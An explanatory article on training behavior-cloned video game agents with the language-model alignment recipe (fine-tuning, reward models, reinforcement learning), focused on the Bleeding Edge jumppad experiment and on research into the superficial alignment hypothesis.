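# Superficial alignment and small-data preference tuning for behavior-cloned game agents

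## What is a behavior-cloned game agent, and which language-model findings are tested on it?

A behavior-cloned game agent is a neural network that plays a video game by predicting, several times a second, which buttons a human player would press. It learns from recordings of people playing, without a score to maximize or hand-written rules, and it copies whatever the players did, including their mistakes. Large language models are first trained in much the same way, to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Their developers then tune them on far less data until they answer questions helpfully and decline some requests. Researchers have since tried the same two-stage training on game agents.

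Work on language models has produced three findings about tuning. Tuning seems mostly to bring out abilities the model already had. A small amount of tuning data seems to have a large effect. And when developers tune a model against a learned estimate of what people want, too much optimization makes the results worse, along a predictable curve. It is far from obvious that any of these findings should hold for a network that takes pixels as input and outputs joystick movements. The evidence comes mainly from the Xbox game Bleeding Edge, the old Atari games used as a standard test in reinforcement learning, and Minecraft.

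### From recorded play to a policy

Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to train a network to predict what a player did from what the player saw. The resulting network, called a policy, takes in recent observations and outputs a probability for each available action. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for the team combat game Bleeding Edge, using a typical design.

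The network receives the screen image ten times a second and no information hidden from a human player, such as map coordinates. A single image omits information, such as what is behind the camera, so the network uses the last 32 images, about three seconds of play. One part of the network compresses each image into a list of numbers, and a transformer, the architecture behind language models, processes the resulting sequence.

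A controller has 12 buttons, each pressed or not, and two joysticks, whose positions vary continuously. Jelley and colleagues split each joystick into a horizontal and a vertical component and divide each component into 11 bins, so the network makes 16 discrete choices at every time step. Sideways and up-and-down mouse movements can be binned the same way. Binning loses some precision, but it lets the network assign high probability to both left and right when players are divided between them. If the network were instead trained to minimize squared error on a single joystick angle, it would average the players who turned left with those who turned right, and the agent would walk straight ahead.

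Training then adjusts the network to make the human's choices more probable. The cross-entropy loss for each question is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the option the human took. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The training objective is the sum of these losses over all questions and all recorded moments, and it includes no term for winning.

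This loss trains the policy to match the mixture of behavior in its data. Suppose that at some fork half the players go left, 30% go straight on and 20% go right, and that nothing on the screen tells them apart. A policy that gives the three routes those same probabilities has an average loss of 1.03, while one that gives 98% to the most popular route and 1% to each of the others has an average loss of 2.31. More data only brings the policy closer to the players' mixture. The base policy, as the agent is called before any tuning, will therefore play like the expert on some runs and like the beginner on others. Jelley and colleagues compare the habits it picks up from novice or malicious players to the toxic answers of an untuned language model.

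In practice the copy is also imperfect, because small errors lead the agent into situations that no recorded player encountered, where its predictions are less reliable. Some games have plenty of video online but no record of the key presses. For Minecraft, researchers trained a second network to infer the presses from the video and used these as labels.

### The language-model recipe, stage by stage

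Each stage of language-model training has a counterpart in agent training. In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word, and a trajectory is one recorded run of observations and actions.

| Stage | Language model | Game agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predict the next token in a huge body of text | Behavior cloning on broad play data, which gives the base policy |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitate chosen answers to chosen prompts | Behavior cloning on a small, chosen set of demonstrations |
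| Comparisons | A judge picks the better of two answers | A judge picks the better of two trajectories |
| Reward model | A network learns to score an answer | A network learns to score a trajectory |
| Reinforcement learning | The model writes answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely | The agent plays, and training makes high-scoring trajectories more likely |

The analogy between language models and game agents is weakest at the prompt. For an agent, the opening screen takes the prompt's place, perhaps with a few seconds of earlier play. But a user can also request a kind of behavior in a text prompt, and a plain behavior-cloned policy has no input for such a request. Part of the evidence that language models need little tuning is that a well-written prompt achieves much of the same effect without tuning, and this evidence has no direct counterpart for game agents. Practice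 is also slow for an agent, since many modern games have to run in real time.

The reward model learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system of chess. Each trajectory gets a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

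The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Training raises the probability of the verdicts that the judge gave. The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred trajectory 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. When the verdicts never contradict each other, the model can also keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between scores, so Jelley and colleagues added a little regularization and rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

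In reinforcement learning, KL divergence measures how far tuning has moved a policy from where it started. For each action the tuned policy takes, the action's probability under that policy is divided by its probability under the starting policy. The divergence, in nats, is the average natural logarithm of this ratio, summed over the actions in a run. Two policies that behave identically have a divergence of zero. If the starting policy took each of three routes a third of the time and the tuned policy always takes the left one, that choice contributes the logarithm of 3, about 1.1 nats. Language-model developers often penalize this divergence during training to keep the model close to its starting point.

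The penalty is meant to limit overoptimization. A reward model only estimates the true score, meaning the quality that people want, and it is most accurate on trajectories like those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. At first this mostly improves play, but it increasingly produces play that the reward model scores too highly, and eventually the true score falls while the estimate keeps rising.

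### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that tuning mostly selects among abilities a model already has. They proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the tuning that turns a model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If tuning is mostly a matter of style, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

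LIMA tested this idea by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback, in 65%. The same base model tuned on 52,000 examples from another collection did worse than LIMA. Training a smaller model on up to sixteen times more data from a single source did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave its answers. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent turns in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%, though on only ten test conversations.

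All of these verdicts are judgments of open-ended answers, where style counts for a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% right on a math test and the math version 46.5%, yet when GPT-4o compared their answers by the LIMA paper's method, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling, and accuracy grew as a power law in the number of examples with no sign of a plateau. A tuned game agent may likewise look right on video while failing at its task, which only a count of successes will show.

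*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much of tuning is style. The researchers froze everything in a base LLaMA 2 model except the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of word, and trained that layer to imitate the tuned chat version. Any gain had to come from choosing words differently, since the earlier layers stayed the same. This recovered all of the chat model's improvement on safety and toxicity, 78% of it on truthful answering and 58% on math. The rest of the math improvement seemed to depend on computation. In one example, the restyled model set out the right steps but added them up wrongly. Another result from the same tests fits poorly with the small-data corollary. Tuning the 7B base model on the LIMA examples raised its toxicity score from 0.77 to 0.86, while the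 chat version scored zero. A small dataset selects the behavior its examples show, and LIMA had only 13 safety examples.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer these critics by restating the claim. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with access to the model:

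$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The hypothesis is then that pretraining makes this length small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the pretrained Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school math, while none of the untuned models tested scored above 29.6%. Across all the methods tested, the smaller Olmo3 7B reached at most 1.1% with random weights, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Under this definition, it does not matter that performance keeps rising slowly with more data. Retraining the last layer is a poor way to find short programs.

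This is clearly more precise, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold for how short the program must be, and the lengths they report are only upper bounds. A short program may also take many examples to find, because they count only the size of the finished adaptation and not the work of finding it, which can use a full dataset. Their control condition, which applies the same procedure to a network without pretraining, does carry over to games.

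*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives evidence against another reading of "superficial", that tuning affects only the final stages of processing. It asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could tell from the models' internal states, both before and after tuning, but the models' answers made poor use of this information, and on average tuning made the answers worse. On another task, judging whether negated statements were true or false, tuning corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. What the models represented about the text stayed largely the same, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the two models whose developers had released checkpoints from every training stage, the weights responsible for the change on authorship were in early layers. In a separate training study, 2,000 labeled newspaper examples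 improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. A small dataset can therefore change a model's answers substantially, and make them worse on material unlike the examples.

### Does reinforcement learning select or teach?

Most of the recent argument is about reinforcement learning on math and code, where a program can check the answer. Researchers usually measure its effect with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If tuning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the tuned model should beat the base model at k = 1 and lose its lead as k grows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several model families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up with the tuned models and then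 overtook them; on one benchmark, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, did enable models to solve problems that the base model could not. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that the current reinforcement learning recipe mainly preserves the base model's range of solutions.

A model given hundreds of attempts will get some answers right by lucky guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that reinforcement learning then helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read a sample of solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one sound derivation. The sample was small and the problems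 were easy, but they saw the same crossover in code, where passing a set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible. Lucky guessing probably explains some of their effect, but not all of it.

Controlled experiments help show when each side is right. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models an invented arithmetic with scrambled symbols, using worked solutions that reasoned forward from the start, backward from the result, or a mixture of the two. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model scored about 60%, the backward-only model about 50%, and the model trained on both at least 95%. This last model improved mainly by learning which method suits which problem. It also got better at carrying out the methods, but no new method appeared. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*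 (2025) reports that reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of the length seen in pretraining. When the reinforcement learning problems were slightly longer than those seen in pretraining, pass@128 rose on longer problems too, which is hard to explain as a reweighting of familiar solutions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a tuned model with its base model token by token. The tuned model solved 19.3% of a set of hard competition problems at the first attempt, and the base model solved 10.0%. As the base model generated text, they substituted the tuned model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model pick its own top choices more often recovered none of it, so the gain came mostly from the few positions where tuning had changed the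 top choice.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on the state of the base model. If the model already produces complete solutions sometimes, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it can do every part but never combines them, reinforcement learning may have nothing to reward. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered each part could fail to improve until a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the parts made complete solutions appear. If the model can't yet do some of the parts, it needs more teaching first. This seems the most useful way to apply the dispute to games, because how often an agent completes a task and whether it can do each part can both be measured before tuning.

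### Three predictions that could fail

Prediction 1 is that tuning makes behaviors the base policy already showed sometimes more frequent, and adds no new ones. A higher success rate is not evidence either way, because it is expected whether or not the prediction is true. The test is to run the base policy many times before tuning and count how often each behavior appears. If a behavior never appears in 1,000 runs, its true rate is very likely below 0.3%, and a tuned agent that then showed it on most runs would be evidence against the prediction. So would a tuned agent that still outperformed the base policy when both got hundreds of attempts at the same tasks.

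The number of runs and the description of the behavior both have to be fixed in advance. Given enough runs, even random button presses will produce almost any behavior. A very detailed description would make every trajectory count as new, while one as broad as "moves around the map" would make none count as new. If the base policy showed every part of a behavior but never the whole sequence, that would be a partial failure, because the behavior would combine existing skills in a new way without adding a new skill.

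Prediction 2 is that tens to hundreds of demonstrations or comparisons are enough, and that pretraining is the reason. These two parts can fail separately. If performance kept climbing steadily through thousands of examples, as math accuracy does in language models, that would be evidence against the first part. Testing the second part requires training the same network from random weights on the same small dataset. If it does about as well as the pretrained network, the data were sufficient because the task was easy, not because of pretraining.

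The same number of examples can also contain very different amounts of information for language models and game agents. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens. A hundred ten-second demonstrations recorded at ten frames a second contain 10,000 frames, and a single comparison used to train the reward model shows only which of two trajectories was better.

Prediction 3, which concerns the reward model, is that the true score should rise and then fall as reinforcement learning moves the policy away from its starting point. Plotted against KL divergence, the score should follow the same form of curve that fits language models. Testing this requires a record of the divergence at each stage and a true score that the agent never trains on, such as the game's own score or fresh human verdicts. It would count against the prediction if the true score kept rising however far the policy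 moved, if the fall came at very different distances in repeated runs, or if another form of curve fitted clearly better. A run that stops while the agent is still improving is inconclusive. If the reward model's score drops together with the true score, unstable training is the likelier explanation.

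## What happened when the language-model training recipe was applied to a console game?

In June 2024, Jelley and colleagues published their work on Bleeding Edge, which they describe as the first to apply the whole language-model training recipe to an agent that works from pixels. The version they presented that year at a Reinforcement Learning Conference workshop gives the same numbers for every stage. A revision of 28 December 2025 turns the paper into an argument about how developers should train agents in general.

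### The task and the play data

Bleeding Edge is a game for two teams of four. Each player picks one of thirteen characters and sees it from behind through a camera the player steers. On the map Skygarden, each team starts on its own small island, at one of four nearby spawn points. To join the fight, a player crosses this island to one of three jumppads, ramps that throw the character onto the main island. Each jumppad leads to a different part of the main island, so players may want to choose based on where the other team is.

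Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always takes one chosen jumppad out of three. An agent that plays well needs about ten seconds to get there, which is around 100 time steps at ten decisions a second, with 16 choices in each step. Random button presses never got an agent to a jumppad. Human players use all three, and success is easy to count because anyone watching can see which one the agent took. The task is a good test of whether tuning can pick one behavior out of a mixture. It reveals little about whether tuning adds new skills, because the human recordings already contain every behavior the tuning targets.

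The play data consist of 71,940 trajectories from 8,788 matches played between September 2020 and October 2022. They total 9,875 hours, or about 355 million images at ten per second. The game's servers had stored the controller actions along with the state of each match, so nobody had to infer button presses from video. The researchers did not filter the matches by skill.

The policy has 103 million parameters and uses the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its input is the 32 most recent screen images, each shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. Training made roughly one pass over the data and took about four days on eight graphics processors.

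### The base policy on its own

The researchers then let the base policy play 1,000 times. Each run began at a random spawn point and ended when the agent reached a jumppad or ran out of time. The agent reached a jumppad in 56% of runs, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. It most often reached the middle one, which human players also favor.

Jelley and colleagues attribute much of the 44% failure rate to differences between the recordings and the test, though some failures may be faithful copies of players who wandered off. The recordings show all thirteen characters, many in customized costumes, while every test run used the character Ninja. In the recordings, the policy also had images from before the player stood at a spawn point, such as the animation that introduces the character. In the test, it started with no earlier images. The paper does not measure how much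 each difference matters.

This leaves two ways for tuning to raise the success rate. It can make purposeful play more likely than aimless play, as the superficial alignment hypothesis describes. It can also adapt the policy to the test's unusual start, which would be a small amount of new learning.

### Fine-tuning on 300 trajectories

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers picked 300 successful trajectories, 100 for each jumppad. All of them featured Ninja and ended at the jumppad. At about ten seconds each, they would total 50 minutes of play, roughly 1/12,000 of the pretraining data. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on four graphics processors, at one hundredth of the pretraining learning rate.

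The agent now reached a jumppad in 89% of runs and split its successes fairly evenly among the three. That is a large gain from very little data, but it may have required correcting only small errors. An agent with a 5.6% chance each second of going irrecoverably wrong would finish a ten-second trip 56% of the time. Cutting that chance to 1.2% would raise its success rate to 89%.

The 300 trajectories came from the pretraining data, so the base policy had probably trained on most of them already. This makes the result closer to pure selection of learned behavior than LIMA's, whose language model had not necessarily seen its fine-tuning answers before. However, a single pass over 9,875 hours of data may not have taught the policy everything in those 50 minutes. Some of the gain may also come from practice with Ninja, the test character, who featured in all 300 trajectories. The paper doesn't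 report fine-tuning on 300 randomly chosen Ninja trajectories, failures included, which would have separated the effect of practice from that of selection.

### What pretraining contributed

Jelley and colleagues ran the control that the second prediction requires. They trained the same network from random weights on the same 300 trajectories for 20,000 updates, until the loss appeared to level off. The resulting agent failed to reach any jumppad in about 20% of 1,000 runs, compared with about 10% for the pretrained and fine-tuned agent.

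So pretraining halved the failures. But the agent trained only on the 300 trajectories still succeeded about 80% of the time, well above the 56% of the base policy, which was trained on a year of play. The task was a ten-second walk across one island, always with the same character. A network can evidently learn most of that from 300 examples, and an experiment on such an easy task will tend to understate the value of pretraining. The comparison also seems to rest on one trained network of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the gap would vary if the researchers repeated the training. In a related test, smaller networks trained only on the 300 trajectories failed even more often.

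The two agents differed more in which jumppads they reached. The agent without pretraining went to the left jumppad in less than 10% of runs, although a third of the runs in its training data went there. The pretrained agent went left in over 30%. Jelley and colleagues call the first agent's narrow behavior surprising but do not explain it. It made the next stage harder, because a person can reward left-going runs only if the agent produces some.

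Jelley, Cao and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuned agents recovered from mistakes better than an agent without pretraining. Fine-tuned agents sometimes missed a jumppad, hit the wall behind it, then turned around and reached the jumppad on the second approach. None of the 300 trajectories contains this maneuver, because the researchers had chosen runs that went straight to a jumppad. When the agent without pretraining missed, it kept running into the wall. It had never seen the wall up close, and forward was the most common action in its data. The project's web page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, shows videos of the two agents side by side.

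If it holds up, this observation is better evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than the success rates are. A tuned agent showed a skill that was absent from its tuning data and that an agent without pretraining lacked in the same situation, so the skill almost certainly came from pretraining. But Jelley and colleagues call the evidence "anecdotal". They do not count how often either kind of agent recovered after hitting the wall, or how often the base policy did so before tuning. Starting a few hundred runs with the agent facing the wall would be a simple way to measure both.

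### Reinforcement learning with one reward per run

The fine-tuned agent reached all three jumppads, and the goal was to make it reach only one. The researchers ran it another 2,400 times and used 1,000 of these runs to train reward models. Instead of asking a human judge to compare the runs, they used a rule that ranked runs reaching the chosen jumppad first, runs reaching another jumppad second, and runs reaching none last. Between runs with the same outcome, the rule preferred the shorter one. These synthetic preferences avoid the mistakes a person would make. A reward model built on the agent's own network needed only about 100 comparisons to agree with the rule on more than 90% of new pairs.

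The online stage used REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent plays a complete run τ, and the reward model then gives the whole run a single reward $\hat r(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. The loss for the run is

$$L(\tau) = -\,\hat r(\tau)\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \ldots)$$

where π is the policy's probability for the action $a_t$ that it took, given the recent images $o_t, o_{t-1}$ and so on. Lowering this loss makes every action in the run more probable, in proportion to the reward. A run with a reward of 0.9 pushes nine times as hard as one with a reward of 0.1, and a run with a reward of zero has no effect. A wrong turn in an otherwise good run gets the same credit as the steps that led to the jumppad. Over many runs this evens out, because wrong turns also occur in runs with low rewards.

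It helps to simplify and treat a whole run as one choice among a few routes, each with an adjustable score that sets its probability. The average push on the score of route i is then

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the route's current probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. Suppose that the agent takes each of the three jumppads 30% of the time and fails in the remaining 10%, and that the rewards are 1 for the chosen jumppad, 0.5 for the others and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.6, and the push toward the chosen jumppad is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The push depends on how often the agent already takes the route, so a well-rewarded route that it almost never takes will barely gain.

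Language-model developers had more often used PPO, a more complex algorithm that estimates how much each step contributed to the reward. Jelley and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Ahmadian and colleagues that PPO is needlessly complex for language models, where the reward arrives only at the end. Their game runs also gave a reward only at the end.

Each agent played 9,600 runs in batches of 16, which gave 600 updates. This took around a day because the game runs in real time. The researchers trained only the last layers, a small network that turns the transformer's output into button presses and joystick positions. Going by the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, this is about 1% of the parameters. They also tried a KL divergence penalty and found it unnecessary.

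With this setup, agents learned to reach the left jumppad consistently. Even the reward model trained on 100 comparisons was good enough, though more comparisons generally gave better results. The layers that process the images stayed frozen, so they must already have contained the features the agent needed to tell left from right. The result resembles the safety result of Chen and colleagues, who also retrained only the last layer. It does not show that pretraining alone supplied those features, because the paper does not mention freezing these layers during the earlier fine-tuning.

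A designer who wants the agent to go to the left jumppad might not need reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data already included 100 demonstrations that lead there, and behavior cloning on those alone would probably have produced an agent that mostly goes left. Jelley and colleagues do not report this comparison. They have in mind cases where clean demonstrations are scarce or the wanted style is easier to recognize than to perform, and they use the jumppads as a measurable stand-in.

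### Preference fine-tuning

Learning to go left took most of the 600 updates. To shorten this, Jelley and colleagues added a stage between training the reward model and reinforcement learning. The reward model scores the runs it was trained on, the researchers keep the top 20%, and the agent does another round of behavior cloning on those. They call this preference fine-tuning. It closely resembles one round of Reinforced Self-Training, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023.

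Preference fine-tuning needs no new play, took less than an hour, and changes only the last layers. When the reward model had used all 1,000 runs, the agent copied its own best 200, or a fifth of them. The selection must have been tiny for the smallest reward models, which used 100 comparisons. Pairing about 15 runs with one another yields that many, and a fifth of 15 is only three runs. Preference fine-tuning still improved the results of reinforcement learning with every reward model the researchers tried.

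This step alone only partly shifted the agent's preference toward the chosen jumppad. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate of reaching that jumppad to nearly 100%. The earlier 89% counted arrivals at any jumppad, so the final agents were both more selective and more reliable. The last failures probably disappeared because the agent was now learning from its own runs, including its mistakes, rather than only from recordings of people who had succeeded.

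### Why right was harder than left

Without preference fine-tuning, agents trained to reach the right jumppad did so in only about 40% of runs after a full day of training. The right jumppad looks no harder to reach than the left one, and Jelley and colleagues had expected the same outcome as with the left one.

The fine-tuned agent's runs that reached the left jumppad started fairly evenly from all four spawn points. Of the runs that reached the right jumppad, 84% started from the bottom-left spawn point and only 1% from the spawn points on the right-hand side, where half of all runs begin. From the right-hand side, the agent almost never reached the right jumppad, which was the behavior that reinforcement learning was supposed to reward.

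By a rough calculation, the agent had very few successes from the right-hand side to learn from. If the fine-tuned agent took the right jumppad in 30% of its runs, and 1% of those successes began on the right-hand side, they made up 0.3% of all runs, or 0.6% of the runs that began there. A batch of 16 contains about eight runs that begin on the right-hand side, so a success from that side would turn up about once in 21 updates. In the simplified formula, with the same rewards as before and the same 10% of failures, the push toward the right jumppad would be about 0.003, compared with 0.12 for a route that the agent takes 30% of the time.

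An agent that always succeeded from the left-hand spawn points and never from the others would score 50%. The observed 40% is consistent with an agent approaching that ceiling. Since a single network controls every run, what it learned on one side of the island could have carried over to the other, but this apparently happened too slowly to matter within a day. This fits Qu's account of language models, because there were hardly any complete solutions from the right-hand side to amplify.

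To test whether the behavior was missing from the start or fine-tuning had removed it, Jelley and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base policy. The base policy learned the two directions more evenly than the fine-tuned policy had, with left still slightly ahead. Its successful runs had also followed more varied routes before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had therefore suppressed a behavior that the base policy could produce, at least occasionally.

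The direct route was worse in other respects. In the same comparison, the base policy started with a lower success rate than the fine-tuned agent, improved more slowly and ended lower. Part of this may be an artifact, because the researchers reused reward models trained on the fine-tuned agent's runs. Few of those runs were aimless, so the reward models may have scored the base policy's wandering less accurately. The training budget was also fixed, and the base policy might have needed another day to catch up.

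Jelley and colleagues do not say why fine-tuning had this effect. They balanced the 300 demonstrations by jumppad, but they don't mention balancing them by spawn point. If most of the human players who went right had started on the left, the fine-tuned agent would have copied that pattern. A designer could then easily fix the problem by choosing demonstrations that cover every combination of start and destination. But this kind of imbalance is easy to miss. The fine-tuned agent had a high success rate and used all three jumppads about equally, and the gap appears only when one sorts the runs by spawn point.

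Preference fine-tuning largely closed the gap, and agents that had it learned to go right almost every time within the same budget. This is a little puzzling because, if about 300 of the 1,000 training runs ended at the right jumppad, only around three of them had started on the right-hand side, so the agent can have copied at most a handful of examples of the behavior it was missing. The likeliest explanation is that copying many right-going runs from the left-hand side made the agent favor the right jumppad in general, even from places where it had rarely gone there, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to work with. The paper does not break down the results by spawn point after this stage, so this is a guess.

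Pretraining also helped more in one direction than the other. Jelley and colleagues repeated the online stage with agents that had learned only from the 300 trajectories, using reward models trained on about 500,000 comparisons. The pretrained agent did much better than a network of the same size without pretraining when the target was the left jumppad, but worse when it was the right one. They warn that these results vary a lot between runs, but the pattern is consistent with the rest of the experiment, where an agent's progress depended on how often it already reached the target before reinforcement learning began.

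Jelley and colleagues conclude in the workshop version, but not in the June 2024 text, that every stage of tuning makes the agent more specialized and less varied. This usually speeds up learning but can make the policy less general and more brittle. Their map of 1,000 runs at each stage shows the narrowing. The base policy's routes spread over much of the island, with many detours and dead ends. After fine-tuning they run more directly to the three jumppads, and the final agents go to just one. This narrowing is useful when the goal is a single fixed behavior, but it becomes a problem when a later stage needs a behavior that an earlier one has made rare.

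### From an experiment to a position

In their 2024 abstract, Jelley and colleagues asked how the language-model procedure "can be applied to aligning agents". In the December 2025 revision, they argue that developers should train agents like language models, because this would make the agents' behavior more general, more robust and better aligned with what people want. They also call the work a position paper and the experiment a proof of concept.

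The case for training an agent on recorded play rests on the weaknesses of two alternatives. Conventional reinforcement learning needs a carefully designed reward function, and its agents are hard to scale to new tasks. An existing language model could choose the actions instead, but according to the revision, such models struggle to act in complex environments. Training on recorded play would keep the recipe that made language models general while replacing text with observations and actions.

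The jumppad experiment shows that every stage works on a commercial game, from pixels, with modest computing. Alignment with a stated goal is the best supported of the three claims, since the final agents did what the rule required almost every time. The evidence for robustness is the anecdote about the wall and the halved failure rate, but the narrowing that came with each stage of tuning counts against it. The experiment provides little evidence about generality because it covers one task on one map with one character.

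The 2024 versions describe obstacles to wider use. The method requires a large archive of human play, which a game still in development does not have. Jelley and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many similar games could make up for the missing data, but they did not try this. Real designers would also have to judge the runs themselves, and they would be less consistent than a rule.

Practice time is another obstacle. The 9,600 runs took about a day because each lasted around ten seconds. The same number of ten-minute runs would take more than two months on one machine. Jelley and colleagues mention several ways to reduce practice, such as repeating preference fine-tuning in rounds or using language-model methods that learn from comparisons without any new play. They leave open how far an agent can get without practicing in the game.

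## How many comparisons does a reward model for game play need?

In Bleeding Edge, a reward model trained on about 100 comparisons was good enough to teach the agent to go left. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour, which would make this kind of tuning practical for a single game designer. But the count alone can be misleading, because how much the model learns from each comparison depends on how the researchers pair the runs and how obvious the difference is between a good run and a bad one.

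### Building a reward model from the agent

Each Bleeding Edge reward model has a frozen part, which turns every time step of a run into a list of numbers, and a small trainable network, which turns those lists into one score for the run. In the main version, the frozen part is the fine-tuned agent. It processes the recorded run, and the reward model uses the 1,024 numbers that the agent's transformer produces at each step, before the layers that choose the buttons. These numbers can reflect the last three seconds of play. The trainable network reduces each step to three numbers and then combines the results from 100 steps.

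To test whether copying human players had taught the agent anything useful for judging runs, the researchers also built a baseline that replaces the agent with a random projection. The projection multiplies the pixels of a single image by fixed random weights to get 512 numbers. The trainable network has the same design in both versions.

The test used 1,400 runs that the reward models had not trained on. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model orders the same way as the labeling rule. Reward models that used the agent's features passed 90% accuracy at about 100 comparisons and reached about 100% at 500,000, with the same trend for the left and right jumppads. Those that used random projections were less accurate at every number of comparisons, and their results varied widely.

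Random guessing would score 50% on this test, but a fairer benchmark is a model that ignores the jumppads and always picks the shorter run. The rule ranks runs with the same outcome by duration, and failed runs last the full ten seconds. Suppose that the agent takes the chosen jumppad in 30% of runs, another one in 60% and none in 10%. The shorter run is then the better one in about 63% of pairs on duration alone. In another 36%, one run reached the chosen jumppad and the other reached a different one, and the shorter run is better about half the time. This model would therefore score about 80%. Duration is also easy to detect, because the researchers padded short runs with black images.

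The 90% accuracy is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a reward model that handled duration perfectly could reach it while getting only about three quarters of the pairs that depend on the jumppad right. The stronger evidence is that agents trained with the smallest reward model learned to go left consistently, so that model must have recognized the left jumppad reasonably well.

The accuracy of the random projections generally rose with more comparisons when the target was the left jumppad, but fell to about 20% when the target was the right one. Jelley and colleagues suspect that these reward models learned the starting point instead of the goal. Most runs that reached the right jumppad began at the bottom-left spawn point, so a reward model could learn to score short runs that start there higher.

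That can't be the whole explanation, because the test runs came from the same agent and should have had the same imbalance. A model with this preference should therefore have scored well above 80%. A score of 20% is roughly what a model would get by always preferring the longer run, and the paper gives no breakdown that would show why a model might do that. The test still has a weakness, because a reward model that had learned only the starting point would look accurate on these runs but would fail to teach the agent to reach the right jumppad from anywhere else. Reporting accuracy separately for each spawn point would reveal this.

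### How many runs are in 100 comparisons?

The researchers did not collect 100 separate pairs of runs. They took a set of runs and compared each one with every other. A set of M runs gives

$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, so 15 runs are enough for 105 comparisons, and the full training set of 1,000 runs gives 499,500. Going from about 100 comparisons to about 500,000 looks like a 5,000-fold increase in data, but it takes only 67 times as many runs.

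Most of these comparisons also repeat what others already imply. If run A beats run B and B beats C, A must beat C. Fifteen runs have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and singling out one takes about 40 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The 105 comparisons among those runs therefore contain at most about 40 bits together. The 499,500 comparisons among 1,000 runs contain at most about 8,500 bits, or one bit for every 59 comparisons.

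An appendix to the paper overestimates the benefit of having judges rank five runs at once. It counts the ten resulting comparisons as 2 bits per run, compared with 0.5 when judges see separate pairs. But five runs have only 120 possible orders, which amounts to 6.9 bits, or about 1.4 per run. The gain is therefore closer to threefold than to the appendix's fourfold. Ranking five runs at once is still a good idea, and it requires little extra viewing.

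Counting runs makes the result more impressive in one respect. Of 15 runs, four or five would reach the chosen jumppad and one or two would fail, so the reward model would have learned to recognize the goal from only about five examples.

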